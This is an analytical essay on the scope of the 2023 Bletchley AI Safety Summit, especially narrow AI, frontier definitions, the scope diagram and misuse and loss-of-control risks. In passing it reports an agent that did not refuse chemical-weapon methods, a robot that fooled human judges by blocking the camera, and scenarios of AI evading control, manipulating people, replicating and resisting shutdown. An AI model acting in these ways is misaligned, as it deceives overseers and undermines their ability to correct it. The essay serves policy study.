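# Narrow AI in the Scope of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

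## The summit and the terms it used

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted it at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first in a series that continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). The summit's declared subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government defined as general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best of the day. A few specialised, or "narrow", systems were also in scope if they had dangerous capabilities.

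### Who met and what they agreed

About 150 representatives took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government had planned for around 100. Its *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists countries including the United States, China, Kenya and Rwanda, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent. Universities, civil-society groups and bodies such as the UN and the OECD also attended. The spread of countries was deliberate. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts nine countries, including China, that belonged to none of the usual groups for AI diplomacy (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI).

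The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September 2023, in *UK government sets out AI Safety Summit ambitions*:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why they call for action
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas where countries could do safety research together, such as evaluating models and developing standards
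- a showcase of how safe development would let AI do good around the world

The first three of the summit's five objectives refer to frontier AI. None of the five mentions narrow AI, and the government kept the same objectives, word for word, when it later brought narrow systems into scope.

The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day. It is a political statement without legal force. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", and their only dated plan is to meet again in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) discusses the Declaration among voluntary commitments by governments. Several participants at Bletchley thought that voluntary commitments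 would eventually need a legal footing. Sunak acknowledged that binding requirements would "likely be necessary", as the law firm Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports, but his government said after the summit that it "will not rush to legislation".

So a developer took on no obligations when its system fell within the summit's scope. The wording did settle which systems 28 countries were prepared to describe jointly as a safety risk. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs a week later that the Declaration was the first shared statement on what frontier AI is, which he said had been "a contentious issue before we started the process" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

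### General, narrow, frontier, dangerous

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The standard example in 2023 was GPT-4, the large language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. A large language model learns from a huge body of text, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word. This training enables it to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code.

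A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many later tasks. The term, which comes from Stanford, emphasizes what happens after training. Meta's LLaMA is a good example. Meta announced it in February 2023, and the next month Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

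*Narrow AI* is an AI system designed for a single task or a small set of tasks. The UK government set out the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023; the Introduction, from here on), whose glossary adds that what such a system learns from its task does not automatically transfer to others. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (October 2023) gives the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from text.

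The Stanford definition of a foundation model, which Anderljung and colleagues quote, gives the original DALL-E as an example. One family of image generators is therefore called a foundation model in one document and narrow AI in another. Both labels are defensible, because a model can be trained on broad data and still produce only one kind of output. But a reader who treats "foundation model" and "narrow AI" as opposites, when they can overlap, will misread some of the 2023 documents.

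*Frontier AI*, in the UK's 2023 usage, means highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". The government's examples were the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition compares models with the best available today, the category has no permanent members, and GPT-4 would no longer qualify. The continuing improvement of the best models was much of the reason for holding the summit. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had cost a rumoured $60 million to train. He expected models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, whose abilities nobody, including their developers, could state in advance.

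A *dangerous capability* is something a system can do that could contribute to severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues offer four examples:

- letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- mounting catastrophic cyberattacks
- evading human control by deception

They also cite early signs from a research group that built an agent on top of a language model and connected it to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory. The group reported that in some cases the model did not refuse to outline and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

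Generality and danger are separate properties, and keeping them apart clears up much of the later confusion about scope. AlphaGo is neither general nor dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that was dangerous but narrow. When researchers used it to search for the most toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with a predicted toxicity as high or higher, but it could do very little else. The language models of 2023 were extremely general, yet Anderljung and colleagues judged that the foundation models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, and Clifford called the risk from them "relatively low". Both judgments were about the models of 2023. By September 2026 OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, had named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level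 for cyber capability on its own scale.

### Where "frontier AI" came from

The most likely source of the summit's key term is that same July 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*. It has 24 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities and think tanks. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), a briefing from the eve of the summit by Charlie Hawes and Cosima Lumley of the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to the paper. The government said only that its definition built on existing ones from civil society and companies.

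Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A model must therefore be both broad and potentially dangerous to qualify. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. As a first approximation, they suggest looking at models trained with very large amounts of computing power, perhaps 10^26 operations, which was possibly more than anyone had used by then.

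Narrow models fail the first condition, and the paper explicitly excludes them "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Some of its reasons concern the narrow models themselves. If somebody builds a model to maximise the toxicity of a compound or the virulence of a pathogen, the harm is intended or at least foreseen, so a targeted rule suits it better than a general regime. The paper argues that existing laws and regulators should already cover the deliberate creation of such a model, and that legislators should urgently amend the law where it has a gap. Liability is also easier to establish, because the developer's state of mind is clearer.

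The rest of the argument depends on features specific to general models. Developers release them through what the paper calls "broad deployment": chatbots, programming interfaces that any business can use, or open release of the model itself. The same model can then end up in many products, some of them in safety-critical sectors, and a regulator who watches only those sectors will miss part of the danger. Anderljung and colleagues divide the difficulty into three problems.

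- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly (they mention modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, and concede that the phenomenon is debated). A model that might be good at almost anything is also close to impossible to test exhaustively.
- **Deployment safety.** Users keep finding ways round a model's safeguards, and the same ability often serves good and bad ends, so that the harm depends on a context the developer cannot see.
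- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is far cheaper, and a model can spread by open release, by imitation or by theft.

These arguments only partly justify the exclusion. The points about intent and liability fit a developer who sets out to build a system for finding poisons. They fit the drug-discovery system badly, since its ordinary purpose was to find medicines and the researchers reversed its goal. The paper cites that system as evidence that dangerous capabilities "are starting to emerge", to support a definition that excludes it. Proliferation does not separate the two classes either. Of the five cases in the paper's table of models that spread, two are narrow by any ordinary standard: StyleGAN, which generates human faces, and AlphaFold 2, which other researchers reproduced and released openly as OpenFold about two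 years after DeepMind announced it. The argument from unexpected capabilities and breadth of deployment is stronger, because testers have fewer things to check in a system with one job.

The boundary is imprecise. In an appendix, the paper tentatively defines "broad" training data as data about many economically or strategically useful tasks, which includes a large crawl of the web but not weather records. It then calls the concepts vague and describes none of its approaches as fully satisfying. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in a single narrow field still counts as frontier AI, because the definition excludes systems based on how narrow the model is, regardless of how narrow or wide the danger is.

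The UK government did not copy the definition. It kept the breadth and dropped the danger, so that a model counts as frontier AI by being general and at least as capable as the best. This is close to an alternative that some of the paper's authors preferred, on the ground that it spares a regulator from having to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding whether the rules apply to it. The change matters for narrow AI. In the July paper danger is part of what "frontier" means, and dangerous narrow systems are outside by stipulation. Take danger out of the definition and it has to come back as a separate test of what a safety summit should discuss, and a narrow system can pass that test. This is an inference from the two definitions; the government did not give it as a reason. Still, opinion among the specialists seems to have been movable. Four of the July authors (Anderljung, Barnhart,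 Cass-Beggs and Trager) are also among the authors of the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, which recommends that the summits concentrate on "advanced AI" and defines this as "general-purpose or specialized" systems at or beyond the level of today's most powerful. (Both papers warn that not every author endorses everything in them.)

### The statement of 4 September

The UK government first described the summit's subject on 4 September, in the statement that set out the five objectives. It said the meeting would deal with risks that "the most powerful AI systems" create or make much worse, especially where those systems have potentially dangerous capabilities. Its one example was the spread of access to information that could undermine biosecurity, and it did not mention narrow AI.

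Most of the statement suggests that the summit was about general-purpose models, although "most powerful" does not strictly require a system to be general, and the government would call AlphaFold "powerful" in October. The statement refers to frontier AI throughout and to the emergence of "models with increasingly general capabilities". Its biosecurity example is about information, which a chatbot supplies, whereas a specialised design tool would supply a molecule or a protein. Anyone who had read the July paper would have concluded that the summit was only about general-purpose models. Three weeks after the statement, on 25 September, the government published the Introduction, which included "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope.

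## The September 2023 introduction and its diagram

The Introduction is a short piece of official guidance. The UK government logged three updates to it by 31 October: a new date for an online question session, a summary of the events before the summit, and the list of attendees. None concerned the scope. The text mentions narrow AI in four places (the opening statement of scope, a paragraph of reasons, a remark about harms and the glossary). Narrow AI also appears in a diagram that sorts AI systems into those the summit would discuss and those it would leave out.

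### The opening statement of scope

The UK government began by saying that the summit would select types of AI system by the risks they might pose. These risks could come from AI's most potentially dangerous capabilities, which the government identified at the frontier of general-purpose AI and in "in some cases specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities".

This sentence applies the same test, danger, to both kinds of system. The government expected to find that danger in frontier models and a few narrow systems. The part about narrow AI is more hedged ("in some cases", "specific", "can"), but a reader who stopped here would conclude that what a system could do mattered more than how broad it was.

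The next paragraph defines frontier AI by breadth and by comparison with the best models of the day, without mentioning danger. The government added that it was still working to identify where the frontier was. The document therefore draws the line in two ways, by danger and by comparison with the best models. The diagram uses the first for narrow systems and the second for general ones.

### Narrow systems and narrow uses

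A little further on, the government explained why narrow AI belonged at a summit on frontier AI. It began badly, writing that alongside frontier AI it would be important to consider the risks "of this technology in use cases", and adding, "We refer to this sometimes as narrow AI systems."

A use case is something people do with a technology, whereas a narrow system is something people build. The glossary at the end of the same document defines such a system as AI "designed to perform a specific task". A school that marks essays with GPT-4 has a narrow use for a general model. A protein-design model that one laboratory uses for vaccines and another for industrial enzymes is a narrow system with several uses. The glossary entry for frontier AI includes the statement that it "can then enable narrow use cases", which presents narrow use cases as a product of general models.

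The rest of the document shows that "narrow AI" does not mean applications of frontier models, even though "this technology" most naturally refers to frontier AI. The next sentence describes narrow AI as a tool for general AI, which requires two separate systems, and the diagram's example of dangerous narrow AI is models for bioengineering. The literal reading would also give the summit a strange remit, covering every homework helper that runs on GPT-4 but not a specialised tool for designing proteins.

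The glossary's meaning is therefore the one to use. But the slip matters because the government gave its reasons only in this passage. A reader who saw "use cases" there could reasonably take "narrow AI" to mean everyday applications and their harms, such as bias, and the government was in fact leaving those harms for other forums to discuss.

The document's two formats also differ in wording and punctuation, and the PDF makes better sense on both counts. The PDF, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, refers to "certain use cases", which singles out some uses as risky, while the web version has only "use cases", which covers every use. In the PDF, a dash attaches the remark about terminology to the main clause, so the words that follow, "This is because", introduce the reasons for considering narrow AI at all. The web version has a full stop instead of the dash, so "This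 is because" seems to explain why the government sometimes says "narrow AI systems".

This is not evidence of a change of policy. Both versions contain typing errors (the PDF has "werefer", the web page "It a specific type"), and neither is exactly the text of 25 September. The copy of the PDF on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, has the corrected date for the question session, and the web page has an extra sentence that recounts events from the weeks before the summit.

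### The two reasons and what they would cover

The government's two reasons were that it could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be" or how much risk would come from "the use of narrow AI as tools for general AI".

The most expensive models of 2023 were general ones, but nobody could rule out that a future specialised system would turn out to be the most dangerous. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, an annex to the discussion paper, allows for both possibilities. In one scenario, a system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its applications. In another, the AI "Wild West", many different actors run moderately capable systems, and tools tailored for malicious use are on the rise.

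If nobody knows which narrow system will matter, that is a reason to monitor narrow AI in general, but a poor reason to admit only the narrow systems that are already dangerous, as the government did. The argument also justifies a wider scope than the government can have wanted. "How narrow or general" describes a scale, and if the riskiest future system could sit anywhere on it, that system could also be a fairly general model of middling ability, like the ones in the Wild West, which the diagram leaves out. The organisers of a two-day meeting for about a hundred people have to limit its scope, but uncertainty about future systems doesn't help them decide where to set the limit.

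The argument about tools is more concrete. Suppose a language model is bad at designing proteins but good at planning, writing code and reading results. If it has access to a protein-design model, it can break a request into steps, pass the design step to that model, check the result and continue. Together, the two models can do something neither could do alone, and a person who couldn't operate the specialist model can ask for a design in plain English.

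People were already building systems like this in 2023. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* lists using narrow and more general models together as one way frontier AI might become more capable. It cites HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT assigned tasks to specialised models from the public Hugging Face library. It also notes that such improvements need little computing power, so a wide range of people could make them cheaply once they had access to a trained model.

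This argument would justify a different list of narrow systems. A narrow system that is harmless on its own could be in scope if it adds enough to a general model, and the assessment would have to cover the two together. The argument also applies to tools that are not AI. The discussion paper mentions web browsers, calculators, databases and robot actuators among the tools for frontier models, and a robot in a chemistry laboratory may add more danger than another AI model would.

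Someone who wanted a summit purely about frontier AI could also use this argument. If narrow tools become dangerous when a general model uses them, then making general models safe would address the danger from the tools. But many of the tools are already in circulation, and it seems likely that somebody will connect them to a model without safeguards. That model could easily be some way behind the frontier, which is a reason to cover models that the diagram excludes.

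Neither uncertainty nor tool use supports the category the government created, which is narrow AI with dangerous capabilities of its own. The government could have supported it with a simpler reason, which is that some specialised systems could help someone do severe harm. It came close to saying this in its opening sentence, where it wrote that narrow AI "can hold" such capabilities, but left it out of the paragraph explaining why narrow AI was included. This reason is the strongest of the three because it depends on what particular systems can do, which can be settled with evidence.

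### "Very specific narrow systems"

The government next mentioned narrow AI just below the diagram, where it introduced the two kinds of risk it was concerned with, misuse and loss of control. It wrote that a small set of potential harms were most likely to arise at the frontier, "or in a small number of cases through very specific narrow systems".

The wording has changed from "some cases" to "a small number of cases", and from "specific" to "very specific". "Very specific" could describe systems with an unusually narrow job, or a handful of particular systems that an expert could name. Only the second meaning makes much sense here, since a system does not become more dangerous as its job gets smaller. However, the Introduction contains no list of such systems, and the diagram shows only a field of work, bioengineering.

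After this remark, the introduction does not mention narrow AI again until the glossary. In the next paragraph, the government describes the summit as "looking specifically at frontier AI safety", and further down it describes the scope, without qualification, as the safety risks of frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that the event would deal "only" with frontier AI, although the same article quoted the words about very specific narrow systems. "Only" was wrong, but it was an easy mistake to make. The government's summary of its pre-summit events, updated on 31 October, would not have corrected it, because it called the summit "predominantly focused" on the risks of frontier AI and did not mention narrow AI.

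### The glossary entry

The glossary defines narrow AI in two slightly inconsistent sentences. The first limits it to systems that perform one specific task, while the second includes those that perform "a single task or narrow set of tasks". The second definition is more usable because few real systems do exactly one thing.

The entry's last clause, on whether knowledge transfers, matters most. Without it, a large language model would qualify as narrow, because predicting the next word is a single task. GPT-4 counts as general only because what it learns from that task carries over to others.

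The PDF and the web page also differ on transfer. The PDF says that what a narrow system learns will not automatically be transferable "to a wide variety of tasks", while the web page omits that last phrase. The PDF's wording fits the definition of frontier AI, which also requires "a wide variety of tasks", so a system that transfers its knowledge to a few related jobs can still be narrow. Under the web page's wording, any automatic transfer would count against calling a system narrow. A model that learns from protein sequences and is useful for several jobs in biology is therefore narrow according to the PDF but a doubtful case according to the web page.

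Later definitions were simpler. The discussion paper's glossary, published a month later, leaves out design and transfer and defines narrow AI only by whether a system performs well on a single task or a narrow set of tasks. This is easier to check because it depends on tests of the system rather than its makers' intentions. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a roundtable that the think tank Demos held with the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes narrow systems by their inputs, which are narrow data sets for specific tasks in specific contexts. The briefing also discusses a model's capability and its generality under separate headings, which leaves room for a narrow system to be very powerful, and it gives AlphaFold as an example.

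### The four boxes

The diagram divides AI systems into four groups. When the government reprinted it in the discussion paper, it also described the groups in words:

- **In scope:** narrow AI with dangerous capabilities (for example, AI models for bioengineering)
- **In scope:** frontier AI (for example, cutting-edge large language models)
- **Out of scope:** low-risk narrow systems
- **Out of scope:** sub-frontier foundation models

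The diagram is clearer than the text around it. It omits the term "use cases" and gives narrow AI its own box instead of a subordinate clause. It is also stricter in one respect, because its label is narrow AI "with dangerous capabilities", while the opening sentence refers to narrow AI that "can hold potentially dangerous capabilities". A cautious official could apply the opening sentence's wording to a system that nobody had tested, but the diagram's label suggests that somebody has already found the danger.

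The two excluded groups have no examples, and the Introduction explains neither. "Sub-frontier" does not appear in its running text or glossary. Readers had to infer that a foundation model was out of scope if it was not capable enough.

### Sorting five systems

The table shows how the boxes work by sorting five systems into them, using the government's definitions as they stood in autumn 2023.

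| System | Most likely box | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low-risk narrow: out | Clear |
| GPT-4 | Frontier: in | Fairly clear, though informed readers disagreed |
| Older language model | Sub-frontier foundation model: out | Clear for GPT-3, doubtful for GPT-3.5 |
| Protein-design model | Dangerous narrow: in | Depends on a judgement of danger, and some models fit two boxes |
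| CV-screening tool | Low-risk narrow: out | Clear for a purpose-built tool, unclear for one that runs on GPT-4 |

A chess engine is clearly outside the summit's scope. The discussion paper gives chess as an example of a narrow task, and playing it well cannot hurt anyone. The best engines beat every human player, so the example shows that skill alone does not bring a narrow system into scope.

Sources disagree on whether GPT-4 was frontier AI. The discussion paper applies the term to the models underlying ChatGPT, and Bristows called GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 the most advanced general-purpose language models of the day. But five days before the summit, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) wrote in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* that neither of the models the public could use through ChatGPT was capable or dangerous enough to be frontier AI. They reserved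 the term for an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI kept in-house and that would explain how to build a bomb when asked.

Their reading puts two versions of one model into different categories because it combines the government's definition with the older one by Anderljung and colleagues, which includes danger as a criterion. On the government's definition alone, the public GPT-4 should qualify, since a model that is among the most advanced must "match" the most advanced. The only real doubt is whether "today's most advanced models" include those that companies have built but not released. If they do, unreleased models inside a few companies set the frontier, and outsiders cannot tell where it is.

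Whether an *older language model* counts as frontier AI depends on how old it is. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was plainly behind the best models by 2023. GPT-3.5 is harder to classify. It ran the free version of ChatGPT, and the government listed "ChatGPT" as an example of frontier AI without separating the two models behind it. But the discussion paper reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median, so a strict reading of "match or exceed" excludes GPT-3.5. The government cannot have meant to exclude everything except the single best model, because it listed Claude and Bard as well. It therefore allowed for models slightly behind the leader, but never said how far behind they could be.

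A protein-design model appears to be in scope because the diagram gives "AI models for bioengineering" as an example, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers all such models or only the dangerous ones. The label implies only the dangerous ones, so somebody has to judge which models are dangerous. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, another annex to the discussion paper, says there are no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics. The diagram also doesn't settle which of the two narrow boxes AlphaFold belongs in. AlphaFold is certainly a tool for biologists, but it predicts the shapes of proteins and does not design new ones.

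Some protein models can fit two of the diagram's categories, one in scope and one out of scope. The discussion paper's references include a paper on Ankh, a protein language model, with "general-purpose modelling" in its title. Such a model learns from a very broad set of protein data, and people can adapt it to many later tasks in biology, so it can fairly be called a foundation model. It is not at the frontier in the government's sense, because it cannot do most of what GPT-4 does. That makes it a sub-frontier foundation model, which is out of scope. But if it could help to design something harmful, it would also be narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, which is in scope. The sensible solution is to include such a model if it is dangerous, since the government had said that it was choosing systems by their risks, but the diagram doesn't include this rule.

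The *CV-screening tool* only sorts job applications, and people usually fear that it will discriminate. The Introduction's account of AI safety is broad enough to include this harm because it covers economic harm to individuals, whether deliberate or accidental. The government nevertheless thought that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with bias and discrimination. Bristows expected much of that work to fall to regional laws such as the EU's AI Act.

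"Low-risk" in the diagram therefore means a low risk of the harms that the summit was about. A system with this label could still do other harm, for example by unfairly rejecting an applicant. Seger lists discriminatory algorithmic decisions, in settings as serious as parole hearings, among the harms that systems well behind the frontier were already causing.

If an employer builds its screening tool on GPT-4, the underlying model is frontier AI and in scope, but the discrimination is still out of scope. The diagram classifies systems, and the text around it also limits which harms are covered. A topic could reach the main agenda only if both the system and the harm were in scope.

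### Danger for narrow systems, rank for general ones

The protein model and the older language model face unequal tests. A narrow system is in the summit's scope if it is dangerous, while a general model is in scope if it is among the best, whether or not anyone has found a danger in it. A general model with a dangerous capability is therefore out of scope if it is not among the best.

Someone could take a language model one generation behind the leaders and train it further on specialist papers until it can give real help to a person who wants to make a pathogen more transmissible. A purpose-built tool with the same ability would go in the diagram's box for dangerous narrow AI. The language model can still chat, translate and write code, so it is not narrow, and it is too weak overall to be frontier. It therefore belongs with the sub-frontier foundation models, outside the summit's scope.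 It would probably have counted as frontier AI under the July definition by Anderljung and colleagues, because a model could qualify under that definition based on what someone might fine-tune it to do.

The passage of time produces the same result without any extra training. If the best model of one year acquires a dangerous capability, it is in scope. A year later, better models have overtaken it and it is out of scope, although it can still do everything it could do before and more people can probably get hold of it. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Such a model would stay in circulation long after it had left the frontier.

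The government's choice is defensible, because in 2023 rank was a reasonable stand-in for danger. The general models behind the frontier had been in public use for months or years, so people had some idea of what they could do, whereas the next model might do things its developers had not foreseen. Rank is also practical, as some of the July authors saw, because nobody has to judge the danger first. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a companion paper on safety practices, makes the same assumption openly. It says that many AI organisations away from the frontier operate at a lower level of risk, and that the government did not expect them to consider the full range of precautions.

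This defence gets weaker as the frontier advances, because being "behind the frontier" only describes a model relative to others and doesn't limit what it can do. Seger notes that more efficient hardware and algorithms may allow smaller developers to build and run smaller but still highly capable models, and that fine-tuning on specialised data might have a similar effect. According to the discussion paper, fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's abilities in one field at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

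The government could have closed the gap without a new theory of AI risk. It could have put every system with dangerous capabilities in scope, regardless of how general it was, and added frontier models on the separate ground that nobody yet knew what they could do. The Introduction's opening sentence came close to the first half of that rule.

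## Which risks were tied to which kind of system

Just below the diagram, the government listed the two categories of risk it was focusing on. The list matters for narrow AI because it partly explains what "dangerous" means in the diagram's label.

### Misuse and loss of control

*Misuse risk* is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The UK government defined it in the Introduction with examples of new AI capabilities helping a "bad actor" carry out biological or cyber attacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere in critical systems. The next paragraph narrows "bad actor" to "non-state actors", so the concern was terrorists and criminals. A government that tracks dissidents with face recognition is misusing narrow AI in the ordinary sense, but the summit's aims did not cover such misuse.

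*Loss-of-control risk* is the risk that people can no longer direct or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. The Introduction covers this in much less detail, mentioning only risks from "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", where "aligned" means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. The government did not explain what makes a system advanced or what happens when alignment fails. A month later, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* added that such systems "may act autonomously".

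Misuse and loss of control differ mainly in where the harmful purpose comes from. In misuse it comes from a person, and the system may be working exactly as its makers designed it, whereas loss of control can cause harm that nobody wants. Clifford made a similar distinction in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), telling MPs that safety meant both who has access to powerful capabilities and whether a system's actions match its user's intentions. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends, so it is a safety problem only in the first sense.

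### The assignment nobody wrote down

No summit document explicitly states which kind of system carries which risk. Read literally, the Introduction attaches both risks to both kinds, because it lists the risks right after mentioning harms from frontier AI and "very specific narrow systems". Infosecurity Magazine counted the two risks among those harms. The Declaration doesn't settle the question either, because the UK government's published text mentions "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" immediately after a sentence that covers both frontier models and relevant narrow AI.

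The examples suggest a less even split. Biological attacks come first in the Introduction's list of misuse risks, and they are probably the danger the government had in mind for the diagram's bioengineering models.

In its discussion paper, the UK government said it would not cover powerful narrow systems, but it made an exception in the chapter on misuse, where it described how frontier models can work together with biological design tools (AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents). The part on cyber attacks has two more examples that don't require a general model, although the government didn't label them as narrow. One is software that imitates the voice of somebody the victim trusts. The other is malware that stays harmless until it detects its intended target, for which the paper cites a conference talk from 2018, two years before GPT-3.

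In the Declaration, the countries expressed concern about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" without naming a type of system, but for disinformation they referred specifically to frontier AI systems. This is a small clue that their concerns in the first two fields could include narrow AI.

Either kind of system can be misused, because the person supplies the purpose and the plan, and the system only has to supply a skill the person lacks.

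The government tied loss of control almost entirely to advanced, general-purpose systems. The discussion paper refers to "advanced general-purpose AI systems" and "highly capable general-purpose AI agents" (an agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the relevant roundtable as being about losing control over frontier AI, and its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* refers to the fear of losing control of "advanced systems". British politicians have kept to this usage. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a member of the House of Lords quoting the head of MI5 in January 2026 on "non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control.

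This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "advanced" does not mean "general" (AlphaFold was advanced but narrow) and because documents about frontier AI will naturally use frontier AI to illustrate every risk. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford defined frontier models as general-purpose and then named misuse and loss of control as the biggest risks, which on its own would suggest that narrow AI carries neither. The discussion paper is better evidence, because the government deliberately included narrow tools under misuse but, under loss of control, never presented a narrow system as something that might escape human control by its own actions.

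The implied assignment, then, is that misuse can come from general or narrow systems, while loss of control comes from advanced general-purpose agents. It fits most of the documents, but half of the discussion paper's own chapter on loss of control doesn't fit it. (The government stated that the paper was not a policy position, so the mismatch is a puzzle about its reasoning and doesn't amount to a change in the summit's scope.)

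### Handing control over

The chapter describes two ways people could lose control. They could hand decisions over to AI systems until they can no longer easily take them back, or AI systems could actively increase their own influence at people's expense. The first is called "handover" here, and the second "influence-seeking".

Control can pass to AI systems gradually, as organisations adopt them because they are cheaper than human judgement or at least as good. People then trust the systems more than they should. The UK government cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of users of generative AI wrongly believed that its output was always factually correct. It also listed biases that make over-reliance worse, such as the tendency to defer to automated advice. As more of the economy comes to depend on these systems, putting people back in charge gets more expensive. It may also get riskier,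 because the systems have changed whatever they are part of in ways that nobody fully understands (the paper's example is finance). Society could end up moving in a direction that harms it in the long run, even though no developer intended this and many people can see it happening. The government compared the problem to climate change.

The government said this had already begun, citing recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients or recommend the wrong prescriptions. It called these "misaligned AI systems", and they also fit its glossary's definition of narrow AI, because each does a limited task, such as choosing the next item to show or assessing a patient's case.

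Handover of control to AI does not require general systems. A country could become dependent on thousands of specialised systems, each doing one job in lending, pricing or medicine, and find that it can no longer do without them. General systems would probably speed the process up, since one model can take over many kinds of decision, and the government expected people to rely on AI for "increasingly wide-ranging and critical tasks". Clifford seems to have had handover in mind when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about "more catastrophic risks". He described people putting more and more social and economic processes under the control of AI systems, and did not mention systems that resist correction.

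The government probably meant the recommendation and medical algorithms only as precedents, since its next paragraph turns to AI systems becoming "increasingly capable and autonomous". On this reading, they show that people keep using systems that don't do what they should, and the main concern is what happens when people do the same with future, more autonomous systems. But the precedents are relevant only if the same mechanism applies to both, and in these examples the mechanism involves narrow AI.

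The diagram does not account for this kind of danger. It includes narrow systems with "dangerous capabilities", but a recommendation algorithm can do very little. If it is dangerous, that is because a great many people depend on it and it would be hard to remove. The diagram's test is based only on the system itself, so the algorithm would be classed as low-risk.

### Systems that seek influence

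Influence-seeking is the more familiar and more disputed scenario. According to the UK government, an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it had both the disposition to take actions that do so and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures".

A person could deliberately create the disposition, for example by giving a system the objective of preserving itself. The government noted that some groups simply want to inflict harm, while some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. The disposition could also arise by accident. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want from a complex system, so they train it on an approximation, and it may end up with a goal that nobody intended. A system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if nobody can stop it, so one that consistently does whatever advances its goal may act to reduce human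 control without anybody telling it to.

A narrow AI system can learn an unintended goal. In one of the paper's examples, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grasp a ball, and it learnt to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. But to reduce human control by acting against the people who might switch it off, a system must have learnt something about people and about being switched off, which a grasping robot has no reason to learn. Even a disposition to reduce human control probably requires some generality.

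The capabilities certainly seem to. The government named three that could help a system gain influence:

- **Manipulation.** It cited a study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.
- **Cyber offence.** Breaking into computers could give a system money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.
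- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** A system that could copy itself and adjust to new conditions online would be much harder to control. The government wrote in 2023 that no AI system could yet do this, though agents could perform some of the relevant tasks.

Each of these looks like something a specialised system might do. One precedent is the computer worm, which the paper's glossary defines as malicious software that copies itself and spreads on its own. A worm is extremely narrow software, and its author may be unable to stop it. If loss of control meant only that nobody could stop a program, the term would have covered worms well before frontier AI became a concern.

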